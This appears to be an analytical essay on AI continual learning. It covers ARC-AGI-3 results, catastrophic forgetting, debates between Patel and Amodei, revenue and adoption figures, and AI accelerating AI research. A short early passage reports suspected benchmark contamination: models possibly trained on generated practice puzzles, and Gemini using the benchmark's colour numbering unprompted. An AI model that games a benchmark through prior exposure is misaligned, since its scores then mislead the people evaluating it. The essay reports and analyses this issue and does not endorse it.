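Cotra's estimate and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score both concern learning unfamiliar games at human speed, but Cotra had in mind longer games that take hours to learn. For a horizon of 8.1 minutes, her formula gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $30 million, so ARC-AGI-3 tests an easier skill than the one whose cost she estimated.

The training differs too. Her model would have been trained only on learning one game after another, whereas Astra learned from text and many other tasks, and could draw on what it had read about games, mazes and puzzles. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Astra. Even if it had, we couldn't infer the minimum compute needed to train a model that can learn games, because Astra is a large general-purpose model.

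No one outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could give a model such practice on the earlier puzzles, by having a model write new ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the possible puzzles so thoroughly that little would be left to learn during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the benchmark.

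The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but a developer could still generate a wide range of other games to train on.

If Astra did practise on many generated games, OpenAI did something close to the meta-learning Cotra described, and could afford it. If it didn't, the skill came from training on other things, and the hour-long trials in her estimate were unnecessary. Either way, a long horizon did not prevent Astra from learning short games as fast as people do. The result is much weaker evidence about skills that take a person months to learn, where the horizon in her formula could be a thousand times longer.

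### Keeping what was learned

ARC-AGI-3's games are independent, so a model doesn't have to apply what it learned in one game to the next. The test also doesn't measure whether a model improves as it plays more games. Playing the games didn't change Astra's weights, so whatever it worked out existed only in its notes and its context, the text it has in view.

A model could try to learn over weeks in the same way, by summarising as it goes, but this would be hard. A month's work would take 107 million tokens, by the earlier estimate, so a model with the 175,000-token window OpenAI used in its experiment would have to summarise its record more than 600 times. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail would have about a 0.2% chance of lasting the month. At 99.9%, the chance would be a little over half.

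The model can avoid some of this by saving notes in files and looking them up later. To do so, it has to record what will matter later and check its notes when they contain something relevant. Notes also suit facts better than skills. A new employee may be able to write down every customer's name but not how to tell when a customer is about to leave.

Changing the weights would be a more lasting way to learn, and some systems already do this briefly. In test-time training, the system takes the examples that come with a new puzzle, makes variants of them (for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours) and runs gradient descent on them before it answers. This approach scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the foundation's 2024 competition. The 2020 winner scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. NVIDIA's team won the 2025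 competition, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with 24%. The team combined test-time training with generated practice puzzles, using a model of only four billion parameters.

These results show that changing the weights can help a small model learn from a handful of examples, but not that the model can keep learning this way. Test-time training normally adapts the model to one puzzle and then restores the old weights, so what it learns from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next.

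Keeping the changes risks damaging what the model already knows, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The gradient descent formula shows where it comes from. If a model with weights θ takes a small step to lower its loss on a new task, its loss on an old task becomes approximately

L_old(θ − α∇L_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − α (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The last term multiplies the slopes of the two losses for each weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, practice on the new task also helps with the old one. If it is negative, the old skill gets worse, and the new task's loss does nothing to correct this. One step does little harm, but a model that learned on the job for months would take many steps, and the harm could add up.

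Developers can reduce the damage to old skills by mixing old examples into the new training, or by changing only a small set of added weights. Mixing in nine old examples for every new one means about ten times as much training for each lesson, and the developer still has to choose which old skills to protect. Morris and colleagues showed that 13 added parameters can hold a useful change, though only for one narrow skill.

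A deployed model also lacks the reliable feedback that makes test-time training work. A puzzle comes with examples known to be correct, but a model doing office work would have to choose which of its own actions to imitate, often weeks before anyone knew the result. Training on its mistakes would make it more likely to repeat them.

### Few examples, far from the training data

ARC-AGI-3's games also give the learner advantages that much real work doesn't. The rules never change and involve no chance, every game has a definite goal, and a player can get more data by pressing another key. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't make it a general intelligence.

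When the foundation introduced the benchmark, it said reasoning models were reliable only where the underlying model knew enough about the field and exact feedback was available. It added that the kind of efficient adaptation that produces radically new ideas was still well out of reach. Astra's results weaken this claim in its general form, since Astra learned the rules of games it had never been told about. But the results don't show how well a system learns when the necessary concepts are also missing from its training data, because the games were designed to use only ideas that people have from early childhood and that are common in text.

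Banwait's system is a small example of how quickly prepared knowledge can run out. Its program measured shapes, distances and symmetries perfectly in 23 public games that he had set aside during development. When it guessed from a single frame what the objects were for, it was right only 6% to 50% of the time. The system had to act to find out, which takes one move in a game. In the laboratory with twenty results on a new material, finding out could take another month-long experiment, and no benchmark yet measures how well a model would choose that experiment.

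## How useful can AI be without learning on the job as people do?

New employees are often of little use for months and then become hard to replace. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models can't do most jobs because they never make this transition. He later described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.

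### A hundred hours of trying

Patel had spent more than 100 hours building tools to help produce his podcast. He asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, to pick out clips worth posting, and to write essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results didn't improve. His human editors noticed what he and the audience liked and adjusted their work, whereas with a model he could only rewrite the instructions.

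The models did improve within a session. Their suggestions for the first four paragraphs of an essay would be bad, Patel would replace them with his own, and the next suggestions would be good. But the improvement was lost when the session ended. Having the model summarise its work as it went didn't fully solve this. The coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

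He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom plays once and leaves notes for the next. The comparison fits work that depends on skill better than work that depends on facts and rules, which are easier to pass on in notes. One way to judge a job is to ask whether a series of competent strangers could do it if each stayed for a week and left notes. They could probably maintain well-documented software, but they would do badly with a client who expects people to remember a disagreement from last year.

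Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on the podcast that even if AI progress stopped, developers could collect enough data on each task to automate white-collar work within five years. Patel disagreed. He thought that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

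Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the podcast tasks, but that nobody had made this easy to do. He thought most useful work was limited by something other than learning. Agents at the time did worse at software engineering than a person with three hours, usually because they got confused or worked poorly on their own. METR's later measurements fit his view, because models came to handle much longer software tasks without learning from their work after release.

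### Reading up instead of remembering

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the head of Anthropic, Patel asked when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei answered that the AI could do so without the six months, by looking through earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. He had a hunch that this was one to three years away. Models first had to become reliable at operating a computer. On one test of this, their scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

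Amodei expected broad training and in-context learning to provide most, and perhaps all, of what a person learns at work. An input of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at four words a second. He described learning from such an input as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job.

Amodei's best evidence was programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves, and users rarely complained that Claude hadn't spent a year at their company. Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, because code records earlier decisions. Amodei replied that in that case the model was getting from its input what a new employee takes six months to learn. Both points seem right. The disagreement is about how much of the knowledge other jobs require is written down.

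Written notes can carry over some of the rest. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that better notes and longer inputs will make this kind of memory quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also describes a typical failure, in which Kimi K2.5 treats notes at the start of its input as important even when they are irrelevant to the task, so a stray note keeps turning up in its answers. Claude ignores such a note, and training seems able to fix the problem. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), still didn't believe that notes passed from session to session could support whole jobs.

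Developers can also retrain a model often. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in an AI news publication, describes adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Each one takes about as much memory as a short phone video. They work for small changes, but not for turning a model into a different kind of expert. The start-up Trajectory sells a retraining service. Inc. Russia reports that its customers connect an openly available model to their work software, collect feedback on the model's work, and have the system retrain it automatically. Companies that do contract analysis and business valuation already use it. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much the models improve.

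Some researchers expect a more complete solution soon. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and Amodei saw a good chance of it within a year or two. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave even odds that it would be solved by the end of 2028. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was much more cautious. He told Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it was facing and learn from the result without overwriting what it already knew, and that nobody had demonstrated this. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as something to come.

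### Sharing the cost of a skill

Slow learning is less of a problem if many copies share the result. Greenblatt called this strategy "learn once deploy many". Suppose a person needs 500 hours of practice to learn a skill and an AI needs 100,000. If 10,000 copies of the AI use the skill, that is ten hours of practice per copy. With more than 200 copies, the AI needs less practice per worker than people do.

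The sum changes when part of the skill is useful at only one firm. Let s be that part, as a share of the whole skill, and let m be the number of copies working at the firm. If the AI is equally inefficient at learning both parts,

hours per copy = 100,000 × [(1 − s) / 10,000 + s / m]

| Part peculiar to the firm | 1 copy at the firm | 5 copies | 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
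| 1% | 1,010 hours | 210 hours | 15 hours |
| 10% | 10,009 hours | 2,009 hours | 59 hours |

A firm with five copies of the AI does worse than it would with people once about 2.5% of the skill is specific to that firm, but a firm with 200 copies can still do much better than it would with people when that share is 10%.

The formula underestimates AI when the model can simply read what it needs to know. A model might absorb a firm's expenses policy in seconds, even if it would have learned the policy slowly through gradient descent. But the formula overestimates AI when experience is scarce, as with accounts that a firm prepares only once a year.

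In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gives an example of a skill that hardly anyone shares. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. Patel agreed that someone could train such a model, but didn't think it was worth building one for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. People do a hundred such tasks a day, and the tasks keep changing.

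In the same essay, Patel notes that AI companies pay for training environments in which models practise using browsers and spreadsheets, which he argues would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. The sharing argument weakens his case, because a skill that millions of copies will use is worth teaching once even if every copy could learn it alone. Patel accepts this for common tools. Amodei gave another reason for the environments, comparing them to the varied text used in pretraining, which is meant to help the model generalise rather than to cover every possible document.

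Running a customised model can also be expensive. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each token, which is efficient only when many users share each fetch. Patel's August 2026 essay cites a rough estimate that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to make full use of the hardware. A large company might generate that much work with its own version of the weights, but one person with a private version might need over 100 times as much computing per token. Adapters could avoid much of this cost, but only if they can hold what the model has to learn.

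Sharing between copies helps least with a new research question, because no other copy has the answer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how this could affect AI research. Models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, and the paper that introduced it was a tiny part of that material. If an AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist, so later models would understand the invention less well. The essay calls this a "paradigm tax". A handful of write-ups wouldn't remove it. The AI could generate millions of varied examples, but the extra work would slow progress.

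In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, argue that any agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world, because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator. This is a good reason to expect fixed models to fall short somewhere, but it doesn't show how often they have to be updated. For many jobs, a new model every few months might be enough.

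### Broadly useful

AI can be useful in many jobs without being able to take over any of them. The simplest evidence is that customers pay for it. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). If both reports are right, the two companies were taking in about $135 billion a year.

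In December 2025, Patel expected that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and AI would have started earning hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue is already much of the way to that level, years early, even though models don't learn on the job as people do. But $135 billion is less than 0.3% of the world's wages, which Patel puts at more than $50 trillion a year. Revenue on this scale shows that people find AI useful, but it is little evidence of whether AI can replace them.

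Adoption is rising too, though it is a weaker measure because a firm that uses AI once a week counts as a user. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

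The effect on profits is less clear. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 executives, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings, about the same as the year before. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) links this to unwritten know-how that a few experts have and models never learn. But the start-up it profiles, Devotion AI Labs, sells software meant to capture such knowledge, and the survey doesn't test that explanation. Executives may instead be overestimating their own gains, or the savings may not show up in the accounts yet.

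Patel and Amodei disagree about why companies are slow to adopt AI. Patel points out that companies hire strangers all the time, at considerable risk, and that an AI could read a company's files in minutes. He concludes that if companies aren't using AI in place of staff, it must lack some ability. Amodei answers that large companies have to clear new software with legal and security departments and roll it out to thousands of people. He says individual developers and start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large enterprises. Since they all get the same tool, its missing abilities can't fully explain the delay, though they could still explain why even early adopters keep their staff.

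Studies of software show how more work can lead to little more output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. One simple explanation fits the first two numbers. Suppose writing code had taken 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast. The total time would fall to

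0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so developers could make 1.3 times as many releases. Even if code took no time at all, they could make only about 1.6 times as many. A model that learned on the job might help with some of the rest, such as judging what a particular product needs. It couldn't give users more time to try new software.

Patel also reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on code they already knew. They thought AI tools had made them faster, but they were about 20% less productive. The study shows that people's own estimates can be unreliable. Familiar code is also where a person's accumulated knowledge gives them the greatest advantage over a newcomer. But the models in the study are now old, so we can't use its result to judge how much today's tools help.

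These studies don't settle how large the benefits are, but none of them suggests that AI has to learn like a person before it can be useful across much of the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, went further in Transformer, saying that models stuck at roughly their present level without continual learning could still have a "transformational impact", but the evidence so far doesn't establish that.

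### Able to speed up AI research

After Cotra changed her view in 2022, her forecast depended most on AI's ability to do AI research. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were making Anthropic's work about 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. This was his personal estimate, and his company sells the models.

Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its work its models do, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. By that index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company had earlier reported, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Writing most of the code is evidently much easier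 than leading most of the research.

The index doesn't measure speed, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. If work that used to take 26% of researchers' time now took none, and AI didn't help with the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true figure could be lower because people still supervise Claude's share and experiments may have to wait for chips, or higher because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

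OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

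Independent evidence about research quality is more discouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Rerunning one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

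In this study, unlike in the companies' figures, someone outside the company with deep knowledge of the question judged the finished research. But two projects are a small sample, and authors may be hard to satisfy about their own work. The result also doesn't show that better learning would have helped, because an agent can fail at research either by not learning from its experiments or by choosing a poor question.

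The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Agents can save researchers a great deal of engineering while people choose the questions and decide what the results mean. So AI does not seem to need human-like learning to speed up AI research, and it probably already speeds it up modestly. A tenfold speed-up would leave people only a small share of the work, so AI would have to take on much of the judgement too. Forethought expects developers to have trouble finding enough training data on research judgement, because there is much less of it than there is code. Its essay suggests recording researchers' screens or building practice environments for each part of the work. If that succeeds, AI could automate most of today's research methods while still learning new ones much more slowly than people do.

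### Able to replace people in most jobs

Replacing someone is harder than helping them, because the replacement has to do the parts of the job that are new, specific to the workplace or unwritten. Patel argues that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job completely. That may be too strong for jobs with a narrow routine, such as answering standard billing questions. It is more plausible for office managers, nurses and building-site supervisors, who deal with particular people and places and learn many things they never write down.

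Labour market data point in the same direction. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. People of that age have had an education but little time to learn on the job, so if AI mostly has what one can learn from books, we would expect it to compete with them first. But employers might also cut back on junior hiring for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

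Meeting this bar therefore seems to require something that does what human learning does, though it may not have to work the same way inside. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in his newsletter that continued scaling would produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". A system that keeps good notes, reads a firm's entire record and gets a new adapter every night might come close enough for many jobs. But a system that needs 200 times as much experience as a person would still struggle with skills for which the record is thin and feedback is slow, however its developers stored what it learned.

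Collecting the experience that people in the same job share could be quick. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 of them recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. To learn skills specific to one role, AI would have to shadow the person in that role, as an apprentice does. Firms may refuse, because their private knowledge sets them apart from competitors. The essay suggests exclusive agreements, under which a firm's data would train only the AI that works for that firm. Such an agreement would protect the firm but give up the advantage of sharing data across firms, so the AI would have to learn efficiently from one firm's data.

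### Could AI build the missing learner?

AI that can't yet replace most workers might help researchers develop a successor that can. One *AI 2027* co-author gave this as his reason for expecting continual learning to arrive four years sooner than Patel did. He argues that once AI automates programming and then AI research, advances that would otherwise take years could come within months. Greenblatt also expected AI to fully automate AI research before models could match the best people at learning on the job.

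Patel finds this very implausible. People have tried for most of a century to find the algorithm behind general intelligence, and he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could find it. He compares the plan to a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make up the loss by selling more.

However, a researcher can build an ability into something else without having it. Evolution produced efficient learners without being one, although it took an enormous number of trials. Forethought's argument relies on AI having different strengths from people. It considers the point at which a company's AIs, working alone, would make as much progress as its human researchers working alone. The AIs would still need far more data than people to learn a new skill, but they would make up for this with their numbers, their speed and what they had read. Forethought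 expects the paradigm tax to slow the AIs down when they invent unfamiliar methods, but would be surprised if this and the other shortages of data more than doubled the time the whole process takes.

If they succeeded, the effect could be abrupt. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expects training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon. A system that learned as much from each unit of computation as a person does would get more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning from such a run. He takes this as a reason to doubt that efficient learning will come so easily. Patel expects a slower arrival in any case. He thinks the first version will be weak, competitors will quickly copy it, and reaching the human level will take another 5 to 10 years of work. He also expects diminishing returns from experience, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant will rarely see something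 that the others have all missed.

Whether AI could find such a method also depends on how quickly anyone can test it. Forethought proposes developing methods on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones, such as accounting software, an online game or a government computer system. It expects a good method to carry over, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. The algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, and the Transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound.

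These examples show that a learning method can carry over from one subject to another, but not that a method which learns well for an hour will still learn well after six months, when it must build on what it learned in the first week without forgetting it. Testing that takes six months of experience, which developers can run through quickly only if they can simulate the work.
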